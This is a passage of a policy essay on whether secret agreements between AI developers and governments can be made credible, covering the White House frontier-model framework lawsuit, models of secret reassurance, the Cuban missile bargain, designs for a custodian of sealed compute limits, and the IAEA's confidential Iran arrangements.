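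Henderson's answer shows the weakness of Article 18. Its penalty was severe, but someone had to produce a secret treaty before anyone could declare it invalid, and normally only the parties had a copy.

The UN Charter did not end the practice either. In 1956 the secret Protocol of Sèvres facilitated an Israeli attack on Egypt. Deeks treats it as one of the few recent secret agreements of that kind to have come to light.

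Supporters of publication can fairly reply that the norm still changed behaviour. Governments that might have hidden whole treaties hid only parts of them, and their own officials argued for disclosure. But this evidence comes mainly from France, Britain and the United States, which Donaldson describes as "unusually committed" to publicity. An AI company negotiating with a rival has no treaty department whose staff expect to publish the agreement.

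### The campaign to publish the White House framework

The most developed demand for publication in AI policy is for the White House framework for reviewing frontier models. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that officials told companies in August 2026 that they would not publish the framework but planned a public event to promote it later that month. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the text private.

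Critics objected on different grounds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and feared it would burden companies arbitrarily. Nolan reported that Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had co-sponsored a rival bill, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI so that people could see and question its work. Thierer and Trahan would probably disagree about what a published framework should contain.

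On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the terms of their participation. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. In its complaint, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as reported by Berg (2026) in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. It asked the court to order the release of unclassified records by 30 September.

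On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from the conservative-leaning Americans for Prosperity to consumer groups such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued that Congress needed the text while it worked on its own AI laws. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but insisted that it disclose the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

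The White House replied that some aspects of the evaluations had to stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. A spokesperson added that the government would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. That amounts to claiming discretion over unclassified material without explaining what harm publishing it would do.

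The two sides then reached an agreement in September over which records the government would look for. The administration nevertheless declined to produce the key documents, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The fullest account of the refusal comes from a little-known blog that examined the government's letter of 30 October and its index of withheld records. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages:

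- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government cited as the record on its legal authority;
- 28 emails and letters to AI developers naming the "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model.

The government withheld every page and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. For the framework itself, it cited exemptions for national security, information protected by another statute and privileged government communications.

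The national-security exemption covers classified information, but Constantin reported in August that the framework itself was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since, the text may include classified passages, or the earlier description may have been imprecise. The claim of privilege also looks questionable because officials had discussed the document with several companies, although the law on this is complicated. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims as of early November.

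The lawsuit has at least confirmed the framework's title, date and length. Protect Democracy had also asked for any terms of participation that companies received for a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, but the index lists none. Such terms may not exist, or the government's search may have missed them.

### Where publication falls short

The White House's other arrangement with developers shows the benefit of publication. In December officials met the six signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text is public, and then announced dates for implementing it. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Because these dates are public, anyone can ask a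 signatory from 1 January 2027 whether it has hired its auditor.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia have agreed to both the accord and the framework, but no one can learn what is in the framework by reading the accord. Publishing an agreement reveals its terms, but cannot show that the parties have no other agreement.

In the earlier illustrative example of a sealed compute limit, each of the four points had a 0.8 chance of being proved, and the expected loss from cheating was about 10.1, barely more than the gain of 10. Publishing the limit makes two of those points, its existence and its content, certain. This raises the chance of proving the whole case from about 0.41 to 0.64, and the expected loss to 12.4.

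That benefit shrinks if a publication rule leads the parties to make more side deals. If the chance of proving completeness fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the expected loss from cheating would be 10, equal to the gain. Below 0.5, publication would give the party a reason to cheat that it lacked when the limit was secret. Nobody knows how strong this effect would be for AI agreements, but the split treaties in Donaldson's history show that it is a real possibility.

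Advocates can answer by proposing that unpublished terms have no legal force. Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant tried to do this for treaties, and many commercial contracts state that the written text is the entire agreement, which is meant to cancel earlier side promises. Such a clause protects a party whose partner later produces an unwelcome side letter, but it does much less when both parties want the side letter and don't intend to show it to a court.

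Another objection is that publishing thresholds makes them easier to evade. A developer that knows the exact test score at which the government will want to review a model may be able to train the model to score just below that while keeping most of the dangerous ability. Semafor's opinion column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* makes a separate security argument for secrecy. It accepts that secret tests for medicines or car safety would not inspire confidence, but argues that the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway.

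The risk of evasion justifies hiding a threshold from the public only when the developer does not know it either, as may be the case with the government's classified thresholds, or when the danger comes from someone outside the agreement. Secrecy does not stop a developer who already knows the threshold from gaming it. In a secret annex, the parties that wrote the limit also have the strongest motive to game it.

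The coalition's compromise is to publish the rule and withhold the sensitive data. For the framework, the government could publish who conducts a review, how long it lasts and what a developer must hand over, while keeping the test questions and any results about cyberattacks secret. California's law on AI developers similarly allows redactions but requires companies to describe and justify them.

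The government rejects this compromise by claiming that it cannot separate out any part of the seven pages. So much of the procedure has already leaked that it is hard to believe every line about it is sensitive, but outsiders cannot check. The compromise also works less well for some agreements. In a compute limit, the number is the most important part of the rule, so outsiders would learn little from a version that withheld it. And if the parties decide what is sensitive, they can redact the exception that matters most.

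The most serious objection is that some useful agreements would not exist if the parties had to publish them. Deeks points to secret American arrangements that regulate the number, types and testing of American and Russian nuclear weapons, and to others that commit buyers of American weapons to use them lawfully. Some of the officials and reformers in Donaldson's history also came to doubt that secrecy was always bad for peace. Nobody can observe what these governments would have done under a strict publication rule, but they would probably have agreed to less.

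Wilson's distinction between negotiations and results answers part of this objection, since governments can bargain in private and publish only the final terms. It does not help when the final commitment is itself embarrassing. Some advocates would accept losing such agreements because they think a government should not make promises its citizens would reject. A milder alternative is to tell legislators in confidence, as American law already requires for some international agreements. This gives elected representatives a say, but the public still cannot recognise a breach.

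The White House has not publicly argued that it needed secrecy to get developers to agree to its framework. Secrecy may instead have discouraged some companies from joining, since people in the industry told Semafor that those left out of the briefing might stay out of a voluntary scheme they knew too little about. The objection that parties will agree only if the terms stay secret is stronger for a limit between rival states, where each government may be willing to accept a ceiling but not to let its own public, or a third country, see how low it is.

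## The case for relying on private credibility

Two parties who will accept a limit only if it stays secret need a reason to keep to it that does not depend on outsiders watching. Supporters of private credibility think such reasons are common. They argue that each party watches the other and can retaliate against a breach, so a custodian would add little except another person who might leak the terms.

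### Why private promises look worthless

Rationalist theories of international relations give little reason to rely on private credibility. They treat a private promise between enemies as "cheap talk", a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Suppose a government privately assures a rival that it will not train a model above a certain size. A government that means to keep the limit would say this, but so would one that hopes its rival will slow down while it trains larger models. The rival therefore learns nothing from the assurance.

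Yet enemies have sometimes acted on private promises and been right to do so. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) tries to explain why secret reassurance has occasionally led to cooperation, and even peace, between longtime adversaries. She argues that a private promise can put the leader who makes it at risk. A leader who faces strong opposition at home would suffer if the public learned of the promise, and making it gives the enemy the means to expose it.

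The leader also runs what Yarhi-Milo calls "autonomous risk", a risk that neither the leader's intentions nor care can remove. An aide might talk, or a third country might intercept a message. A sincere leader mainly fears accidental exposure, but one who plans to cheat must also expect the enemy to reveal the promise in revenge. The promise is therefore more dangerous for a liar to make, which gives the enemy some reason to believe it.

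This adds a term to the compliance condition given earlier, in which the audience cost A arose only from a broken promise. Let E be the loss a party suffers when outsiders learn that it made the promise at all, and r the chance that they believe the partner who tells them. The party now complies if:

p(B + qA + rE) > G

With the earlier illustrative values (G = 10, p = 0.5 and B = 12) and no chance of proving a breach, the expected loss was only 6, so the party cheated. It now complies if rE is greater than 8. The partner now needs to prove only that the promise exists and roughly what it says. If it has a 0.8 chance of proving each, r is 0.64, and E must exceed 12.5.

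Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, cites experiments in which audiences punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. A hawkish public may hardly mind when its leader breaks a promise to a rival, but be furious that the leader made one. Publishing such a promise would add little to its credibility, and keeping it secret would preserve the rival's leverage, because the rival could threaten to reveal it.

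That leverage works only if the enemy would reveal the promise after a breach and otherwise keep quiet. But revealing it ends whatever the enemy was gaining from the arrangement, and may embarrass its own government. A leader who has broken the promise can also tell angry voters that it was always a trick.

Yarhi-Milo tests her theory on Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and on the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that produced the first Oslo Accord in 1993. The Oslo talks ended in a signed public agreement, so they are better evidence that secrecy helps enemies reach a deal than that a hidden term can last. Nixon's assurances are closer to an undisclosed term. Both cases led to some cooperation, but attempts that failed because the enemy did not believe the promise probably leave fewer records.

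Other scholars have questioned whether a message needs publicity to be believable. Min and Azusa Katagiri argue that private statements may be more informative than public ones. In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo extend the idea to covert action. They think Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, for example, conveyed his intentions to his adversaries. But a bombing campaign signals willingness to fight, and Yoder argues that a state generally finds it harder to convince a rival of its restraint, because measures such as cutting its own forces leave even an honest state more exposed to attack.

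### The cost of hiding a breach

A party can also earn trust by not behaving suspiciously. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) use a formal model to show when a state that merely looks cooperative should be believed.

The model has a sender and a receiver. The sender either cooperates or defects by pursuing a policy that exploits the receiver. Senders differ in how much they lose by defecting, and the receiver does not know which type it faces. A sender that defects also chooses how much secrecy to use. The receiver then sees either a defection or apparent cooperation, and decides whether to contain the sender, at some loss to itself, or accommodate it.

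The people who carry out a policy have to talk to each other. A government can keep the policy secret by monitoring its staff and restricting who speaks to whom, but the policy then works less well.

Yoder and Spaniel's *Supplementary Appendix for “Costly Concealment”* (2022) contains the mathematics. Let s be the amount of secrecy, α the damage that secrecy does to the policy, and t the transparency of the sender's government. A defection that the receiver accommodates is worth 1 − αs to the sender, and it escapes notice with probability s(1 − t). Take the case in which the receiver contains every defection it sees and accommodates everyone else. The sender's expected gain, before subtracting its own cost of defecting, is:

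s(1 − t)(1 − αs)

The sender's gain from defecting, before subtracting the cost of doing so, is greatest when s = 1/(2α), where it equals (1 − t)/(4α). A sender that would pay q to cooperate defects only when its cost of defecting is below q + (1 − t)/(4α). Greater transparency lowers that threshold, so fewer senders defect, and the receiver is more likely to notice those that do.

For example, suppose α = 1 and q = 0.2, the senders' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and containment costs the receiver 0.3. If transparency is zero, 45% of senders defect and half of them escape notice, so a receiver that sees nothing wrong should still think there is a 29% chance that the sender has defected. If transparency is 0.8, only 25% defect and one in ten of those escapes notice, so a receiver that sees nothing wrong should put the chance at about 3%.

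Yoder and Spaniel conclude that a lack of hostile signs is a credible signal of good intentions to the extent that concealment is difficult. They illustrate this with Germany's attempts to reassure other powers during the July 1914 crisis. But the appendix adds that some transparency can help a hostile sender. If containment cost only 0.05 in the example, the receiver would contain everyone at zero transparency, but at a transparency of 0.8 it would accommodate any sender that looked cooperative, giving the few remaining cheats some trust to exploit.

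The model concerns hostile policies in general, but much of it also applies to a sealed compute limit. A developer that wanted to exceed the limit would need engineers to schedule the training run, buyers to obtain chips and managers to explain the bill. It could divide the work among teams that did not know the total, though this would probably slow the project. Because the other developer knows the limit, it may recognise a rumour as evidence of a breach when a journalist would not.

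A rumour about the size of a training run does not necessarily reveal the annex. But a company that cannot keep its training runs secret may also be unable to provide the secrecy the parties wanted for their agreements.

### What secret agreements between states show

Governments act as if secret promises are worth having. Deeks estimates that the United States makes about a dozen legally binding secret agreements a year, which would be hard to explain if officials thought them worthless. She surveyed the American commitments that have come to light, which fall into five categories: intelligence cooperation, military cooperation, nuclear weapons, restrictions on the use of conventional weapons, and economic commitments.

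Deeks compared the objectives of these agreements with the UN Charter, according to Sam Halabi's review for Jotwell. In her own summary, she writes that most of them fit it, but she gives no percentage. The commitments tended to strengthen a state's ability to defend itself, reduce the chance of armed conflict, or advance human rights and other international law.

One of her possible explanations supports the case for private credibility, because in it the partner acts as a check even when no outsider is watching. A government that wants to break the law may prefer not to make an agreement about it, since its partner could leak the plan or change its mind.

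But the survey covers whether the terms were lawful, not whether the parties kept them. The sample is also an unreliable guide to compliance. Some agreements surface because they have gone wrong, which would make secret promises look weaker than they are. Other breaches may never surface because neither party wants to advertise them, which would have the opposite effect.

A state whose partner breaks a secret treaty also has legal remedies. Azaria argues that it can take countermeasures, suspending some of its own obligations to the offender until the offender complies. It must first call on the offender to stop and make amends, then give notice of the countermeasures, but it can do both in private. The obligation it suspends may itself be secret. Despite Article 102, the state can also turn to a tribunal outside the UN system, though Azaria accepts that states may rarely do so. She suggests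 that secret treaties persist partly because states trust themselves to enforce their own rights.

Countermeasures against the breach of a secret promise can damage the reputation of the state that takes them. Suppose state B secretly exceeds a compute limit, and state A responds by suspending a published trade concession. Other governments see A break its word for no apparent reason, and A's reputation may suffer more than B's. A can explain itself only by revealing the agreement. If B's promise was political and not legally binding, A has no legal right to suspend a binding obligation in response, though it can still withdraw favours it never owed.

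### The Jupiter missile bargain

The best-known secret promise between nuclear powers helped end the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The United States had its own nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, including a squadron of 15 at a Turkish air base, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

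On the evening of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the President's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin reported to Moscow that the President saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing the missiles from Turkey, but would need four or five months and could not discuss the matter publicly. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. In public, he received only an assurance that the United States would not invade the island.

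Khrushchev also tried to get the other half of the bargain in writing. He sent President Kennedy a confidential letter that set out the understanding about Turkey, and Dobrynin delivered it to Robert Kennedy on 29 October. Robert Kennedy returned it the next day. According to Dobrynin, he repeated that his brother would keep the promise, but said that such a letter might become public one day and ruin his own political career. Moscow had only an oral assurance and its ambassador's reports.

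The President told only a few advisers, not including Vice President Lyndon Johnson. The administration also misled the public. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official accusing Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, of wanting to trade American bases for Cuban ones. Correspondence described in an Archive text reposted on Portside indicates that the official was President Kennedy, who had secretly made much the same trade.

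American officials then had to persuade Italy and Turkey to give up the missiles without telling them why. Italy had agreed by late January 1963, according to Portside's copy of the Archive's history. Turkey's defence minister warned that removal would damage confidence in the United States, and the Wilson Center's *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by Burr and Nuti, found that the reluctant Turkish military needed special incentives to cooperate. The secrecy was imperfect. The same paper recounts that Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Italy that January and reported that "almost everyone" in its leadership believed there had been an American–Soviet deal.

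The US Air Force dismantled the missiles in April 1963. Its leaders knew nothing of the agreement they were carrying out, according to the National Security Archive (2023), but they had orders to remove the Jupiters and make them "unidentifiable".

Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days*, described his meeting with Dobrynin but obscured the bargain. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, the former presidential adviser who edited the book, admitted that Kennedy's diaries had been more explicit. The American side had largely kept the secret for more than 25 years. The National Security Archive (2014) was still complaining that the Defense Department made contradictory decisions about which records of the crisis to declassify.

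The bargain probably held mainly for reasons other than trust. Kennedy gave up little, because his advisers already considered the Jupiter missiles obsolete and submarines could take over their role, so G in the compliance condition was small. The missiles stood in the open at fixed sites, where Moscow had a good chance of seeing whether they had gone, so p was close to 1. Removing the missiles also fulfilled the promise, and after that the United States could have broken it only by bringing them back.

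Khrushchev had some of the leverage that Yarhi-Milo describes, since disclosure would have embarrassed Kennedy before American voters and his NATO allies. Robert Kennedy weakened that leverage by returning the letter, although the removal of the missiles would itself have made Khrushchev's story more believable. Secrecy also hurt Khrushchev, because he appeared to have retreated with little in return. One case is not enough to determine which of these factors mattered most.

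### Successors, disputed meanings and many parties

The bargain had been carried out seven months before Kennedy's death made Johnson president. If it had required years of restraint, Johnson would have inherited a promise that nobody may have told him about. A successor who doesn't know about a promise can break it by accident. The threat of exposure may also stop deterring a breach, since a new leader from a rival party might welcome the publication of a predecessor's private concessions.

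Nixon's assurances to China lasted longer. He told Premier Zhou Enlai that in his second term he would withdraw American forces from Taiwan and break relations with its government, according to *The Governor and the Generalissimo*, a 2023 opinion column from China Business Intelligence. The column argues that one president's secret assurances cannot bind the next. Nixon resigned in 1974, and the United States did not break relations with Taipei until 1979.

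Other assurances survived because officials passed them on. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China* contends that for decades American officials publicly pretended their government had never made an acknowledgment about Taiwan, while privately telling Beijing they would honour it. It adds that worsening relations have severely tested Beijing's faith in these assurances. A private promise can therefore outlast the person who made it, but only if the successor is told of it and still sees a reason to keep it.

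Disagreements about meaning are also harder to settle in private. "Remove the missiles" is fairly clear, whereas parties could dispute whether a limit on "training runs" covers fine-tuning, abandoned experiments and models that another company trained. Scott Bessent gave three versions of the Trump–Xi understanding in a single interview. A party acting in bad faith can exploit this uncertainty. Yoder points out that a state with hostile aims has an incentive to blame its uncooperative behaviour on an issue that its rival cares little about. His example is China's claims in the South China Sea, which could reflect national identity or a wish to control shipping. Similarly, a developer that exceeded a compute limit could blame an accounting error or a harmless research project.

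Qatar and its Gulf neighbours disagreed about what their secret agreements of 2013 and 2014 meant and whether each side had complied. Qatar had promised to limit its help to hostile groups inside those countries. In 2017 several neighbours and Egypt cut ties with Qatar, and Deeks suggests that Qatar's failure to comply may have been part of the reason. Qatar rejected the accusation and claimed that its neighbours had violated the agreements. The neighbours had ample power to retaliate and used it, but the dispute lasted more than three years.

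Adding parties makes a secret harder to keep. If each party has a 95% chance of keeping quiet for a year, independently of the others, the secret has about a 90% chance of lasting the year with two parties and about 60% with ten. A leak also becomes harder to trace. When only two parties know the terms, each can tell if the other leaked them, but one of ten could reveal them anonymously, whether or not anybody has cheated.

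Retaliation also becomes harder. If one of ten developers exceeds a shared limit, the other nine can punish it by abandoning the limit themselves, but each then loses the restraint of the other eight that complied. Each would rather let another developer confront the cheat.

Secrecy can also rule out arrangements that would strengthen a promise. The blog post *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders* explains that secret alliances have to be shallower than public ones, because steps such as stationing soldiers on an ally's territory would reveal the alliance. Monthly visits by foreign inspectors to a data centre would similarly suggest that its owner had agreed to something.

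### Which conditions AI powers and developers meet

The United States and China meet some of the conditions for a credible private promise. Only two countries are involved, and each can hurt the other through trade, as they have done with chips and rare earths. But the threat of exposure is greater for an American president than for a Chinese leader. A president who secretly promised Beijing to limit AI training would have to fear Congress, the press and the next election. A Chinese leader who made the same promise would face less open opposition, though perhaps some anger within the Communist Party. On Yarhi-Milo's account, Beijing therefore has more reason to believe an American promise than Washington has to believe a Chinese one.

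The stakes could also change quickly. Yoder argues that a rising power has a reason to cooperate while it is weak and to stop once it is strong, so its good behaviour today is weak evidence of its intentions. He thinks this makes reassurance harder, but still possible. If a secretly trained model gave one country a large military or economic advantage, the gain from cheating would be far greater than anything Kennedy could have won by keeping obsolete missiles. That country might also be strong enough by then to withstand retaliation.

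The two governments could probably rely on private credibility for promises that resemble the Jupiter bargain. For example, one might agree to postpone the release of a particular model by six months. The other could see whether it had done so, and the promise would expire before most of the people who made it had left office. With a permanent ceiling on training inside secure data centres, the other government could not see whether the promise was being kept, and the promise would still apply after those people had left.

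Rival developers know more about each other than the public does. They share suppliers, and their employees talk and move between companies, so a large breach might be hard to hide from a competitor even if the public never heard of it. The hidden compute limit between Microsoft and OpenAI was also backed by a contract and by Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI's technology. Companies that only compete have less to withhold from each other if one breaks an agreement. They can send disputes to private arbitration, but a court might refuse to enforce the result if it thought the agreement illegally restricted competition.

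An agreement between competing developers to limit what they build could look like a cartel. Revealing it might incriminate both companies, which would normally give them both a reason to keep quiet. But the US Justice Department offers immunity to the first member of a cartel that reports it, so each developer might have a reason to reveal the agreement, even if the other had kept to it, for fear of being reported first.

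## The case for a third-party custodian

When Robert Kennedy handed back Khrushchev's letter about the missiles in Turkey, the Soviet side had no record of the bargain that the Americans had accepted. If a neutral body had held the letter, it could have proved the promise later without either government publishing it. Kennedy feared a leak and would probably have refused this too. Supporters of custody therefore have to show that a deposit gives a wronged party better proof than it would have alone, and is safe enough for both parties to accept.

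No developer or government is publicly known to have deposited the terms of an AI agreement with a custodian. The case for doing so therefore rests on reasoning about how such an arrangement would work, and on the experience of institutions that hold confidential documents for other purposes.

### Lodging the compute limit

In the sealed-limit example, suppose developers A and B have capped any single training run at 2 × 10^27 operations. They ask an outside body, C, to hold the annex.

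The deposit has to be authentic, or B could later claim that the envelope contained a draft or that a junior employee had signed it. An officer with authority to bind each company therefore signs identical copies in C's presence, and C confirms that authority with each company separately. The annex should define a training run and state that A and B have no other agreement on the subject. C could also publish a notice that it holds an annex to the pledge, which would publicly confirm that the annex exists.

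A and B then decide who may read the text. They might limit access to a few of their own executives, or also include named members of C's staff or the inspector who measures their compute.

A careless custody arrangement would let the companies hide a breach by backdating an amendment. Suppose B trains a model with 3 × 10^27 operations in March, exceeding the cap, and in April the two companies raise the cap to 5 × 10^27 and date the change to February. The record would no longer show a breach. To prevent this, the custody contract can say that no amendment takes effect until C receives it. C stamps each amendment with the date of receipt and keeps the earlier versions. A and B can still agree by telephone to ignore the cap, but B would have trouble relying on that call if the companies later fell out.

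An arbitrator, an inspector or C itself should decide whether a breach has occurred. A could expose the annex whenever it liked if its accusation were enough to open the envelope, and B could keep the envelope shut if C needed its consent. Whoever decides should have a deadline and access to B's compute records, and should give B a chance to reply.

If B is found to have exceeded the cap, the release condition might require C to publish the annex, its amendments and the ruling after 14 days' notice. Release on a set date, such as ten years after signing, is simpler because nobody has to decide whether there was a breach. It also covers the case in which both companies exceeded the cap and neither complained.

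The most awkward question is what C should do if A and B jointly ask for the text back. Commercial escrow agents normally follow joint written instructions because they work for the parties. That is reasonable if custody exists only to protect A and B from each other. If it also exists for the public, a joint withdrawal would let two companies that had both cheated remove the evidence. They could do the same by raising the cap to an absurd figure, so the rules on withdrawal and amendment have to match. C could refuse to return anything before the set date, but some parties would then never make a deposit. A milder rule would let A and B withdraw the text but require C to keep a copy until that date and announce immediately that the deposit had ended.

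In the illustrative figures used earlier, a party complied once its partner's chance of proving a breach to outsiders exceeded 0.4, and publishing the limit raised that chance to 0.64. A reliable deposit would raise it just as far, but the partner would then depend on C to release the text. If C does so with probability c, the chance of proof is 0.64c, and the party complies only if c is above 0.625, meaning that C fails to release the text in fewer than three cases out of eight.

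### Storing, reading and judging

A custodian that only stores the sealed text needs few skills and never learns the undisclosed terms, so a notary or a bank could do the job. But it cannot tell whether the envelope contains a serious limit or a blank sheet, and it can open the envelope only on a set date or after someone else's ruling.

A custodian that reads the text can do more for outsiders. It could certify that the annex contains a numerical cap, that the cap counts fine-tuning, and that no amendment has raised it since signing. It could also notice that a definition in one clause cancels a duty in another. Each certificate reveals a little of the content, and a series of them might let a competitor narrow down the cap.

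A custodian that judges compliance needs both the annex and the data-centre records, so that it can compare the companies' conduct with the rules. It offers outsiders the most assurance, because it would have made that comparison itself before stating that both companies had complied. It could also do the most harm, through error or favouritism. The expert panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on would have been this kind of judge, but only of whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

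Dividing the work reduces these risks. C could store the annex, and an arbitrator the companies chose in advance would read it only after a complaint. This is probably enough if the annex contains a single number. If it is full of definitions and exceptions, someone would need to read it at the start, because it would be too late to correct a mistake after a breach.

### Institutions that already hold confidential terms

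Several public bodies receive agreements or contracts that the public cannot see in full. They differ in what they can do with them.

| Body | What it receives | What it may disclose |
|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Confidential arrangements with states about inspections | Findings of non-compliance, but not normally the arrangements |
| Committees of the US Congress | Texts of agreements with foreign governments, some of them classified | Normally nothing classified without the executive's agreement |
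| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Full copies of redacted contracts, when its staff ask for them | It can make a company publish terms that the company wrongly redacted |
| US antitrust authorities | The members and aims of joint research ventures | The members and aims, in a public notice |

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the US executive branch to send Congress the international agreements it makes without the Senate's approval. Since a 2022 amendment, the State Department must report every month, cover some non-binding instruments, and include side letters in the text it sends. Classified agreements go to Congress in a classified annex. Legislators can therefore read a hidden term, but they belong to one party's government, so a foreign partner would hardly regard them as neutral. The Act also covers only dealings with foreigners, which leaves out the White House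 framework for American developers.

To protect investors, securities law requires a company with publicly traded shares to file its important contracts, but lets it redact terms that are immaterial and that it treats as confidential. SEC staff can ask for the full copy and challenge the redactions, and they may return the copy after their review. This could soon matter for AI, since Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. A compute limit that affected a company's prospects might be too important to redact. But the SEC would be reviewing whether the company had told investors enough, and would have no particular reason to check whether it kept to the limit.

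Joint research ventures can notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. A venture that does so generally faces only actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages, if it loses an antitrust case. The Justice Department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025), published in March, concerns a notification that MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, filed in December 2024. The public learns who belongs to the venture and what it is for, while the detailed agreement can stay private.

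The IAEA comes closest to a custodian that judges compliance. Its main safeguards agreements with states are public, but the detailed arrangements for carrying them out are confidential. Its staff know those arrangements and compare them with what they find on site. If the Agency's Board of Governors finds that a state has not complied, the IAEA's statute requires the Board to report this to all member states and the UN Security Council. This is in effect a release condition for the Board's finding, but it does not extend to the confidential arrangements.

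### The IAEA's arrangements with Iran

The best-documented dispute over a confidential arrangement of this kind took place in 2015. On 14 July, Iran and six powers, including the United States, announced a deal to limit Iran's nuclear programme. The same day, Iran and the IAEA agreed a "Road-map" for settling old questions about whether Iran had worked on nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix C* reproduces the public text, which mentions a "separate arrangement" for the outstanding issues but does not include it. There were two, as Gerami explained in an analysis for the Washington Institute. One covered the questions about past weapons work, and the other covered Parchin, a military complex where the IAEA suspected that Iran had tested high explosives for a bomb. The parties were to finish their activities by 15 October, and the IAEA was to give its final assessment by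 15 December.

Outsiders knew from the start that hidden terms existed, roughly what they were about and when to expect a result, but not who would enter Parchin or who would collect the evidence.

Congress was reviewing the wider deal and wanted the texts. On 28 July Secretary of State John Kerry testified that the administration had not seen them, but the American negotiator Wendy Sherman later said that she had seen provisional versions, according to *Access to IAEA Agreements With Iran Gets Controversial* (2015). An IAEA spokesperson said the arrangements contained "technical details" and that keeping them private was normal practice. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA declared that such agreements could not be disclosed under any conditions, according to Tasnim's *Iran Reminds IAEA about Confidentiality of Agreements*.

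The Agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, met the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 5 August and refused to hand over either text. In *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Statement to Media After Meeting U.S. Senators*, Amano (2015) said that he had a legal obligation to protect safeguards confidentiality. He told reporters that if he broke such a promise, no country would share information with the Agency. According to Trend, an Azerbaijani news agency relaying Iran's Press TV, he added that the same applied to the United States.

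His explanation was reasonable, but it did not reassure the senators. Bob Corker, the committee's Republican chairman, said he was "far less assured" after the meeting and that most of the members present had left with more questions than they brought (RFE/RL, *Iran Nuclear Watchdog's Visit Doesn't Reassure U.S. Senators*, 2015).

The Parchin arrangement leaked two weeks later, on 19 August, when Associated Press' *AP Exclusive* (2015) reported that Iran would use its own experts to inspect the site. The United States and the other five powers were not parties to the arrangement, but the IAEA had briefed them on it and they had endorsed it as part of the larger package. Associated Press then published the wording in *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran*. Its source would not hand over a copy but let a reporter transcribe the whole document, and two anonymous officials confirmed that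 the draft matched the final version. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN to let Iran inspect alleged nuke work site, news service reports* noted that the heading, "Separate arrangement II", pointed to another confidential agreement.

According to the Wisconsin Project's *Parchin a troubling precedent for inspections in Iran*, the leaked terms had Iran supply photographs and videos and take a limited number of environmental samples, while the Agency's inspectors watched remotely and had no physical access. Critics called this self-inspection, but the Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, August 20* called that description incorrect. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, Amano said that such claims misrepresented the work and that the arrangements were "technically sound". He added that he had the same duty of secrecy for hundreds of arrangements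 with other states. The American government said it had confidence in the Agency, according to VOA News' *Document* (2015).

After the leak, Amano could say that the published account was misleading, but he could not produce the text or explain which part was wrong. He had only his word to set against his critics' document. A custodian under a strict duty of silence will face the same problem whenever someone leaks part of what it holds, unless the parties have allowed it in advance to correct the record.

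In September the House of Representatives passed a resolution stating that the President had not given Congress the whole agreement, as the law required, because the side arrangements were missing. Amano visited Parchin the same month. Iranian experts had taken samples there, and he said the Agency could vouch for the process. The Agency issued its final assessment in December as planned. The arrangement survived both the refusal and the leak, but suspicion in Congress grew. It is hard to say how much of that suspicion came from the secrecy, since most Republicans opposed the nuclear deal anyway.

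The IAEA was also a party to these arrangements, because it had negotiated them with Iran, so it had a professional interest in defending their terms. A body that held an agreement between two other parties and had not helped write it could have answered the senators' questions with more authority, if its mandate had allowed it to answer them.

### Slowdown agreements and antitrust law

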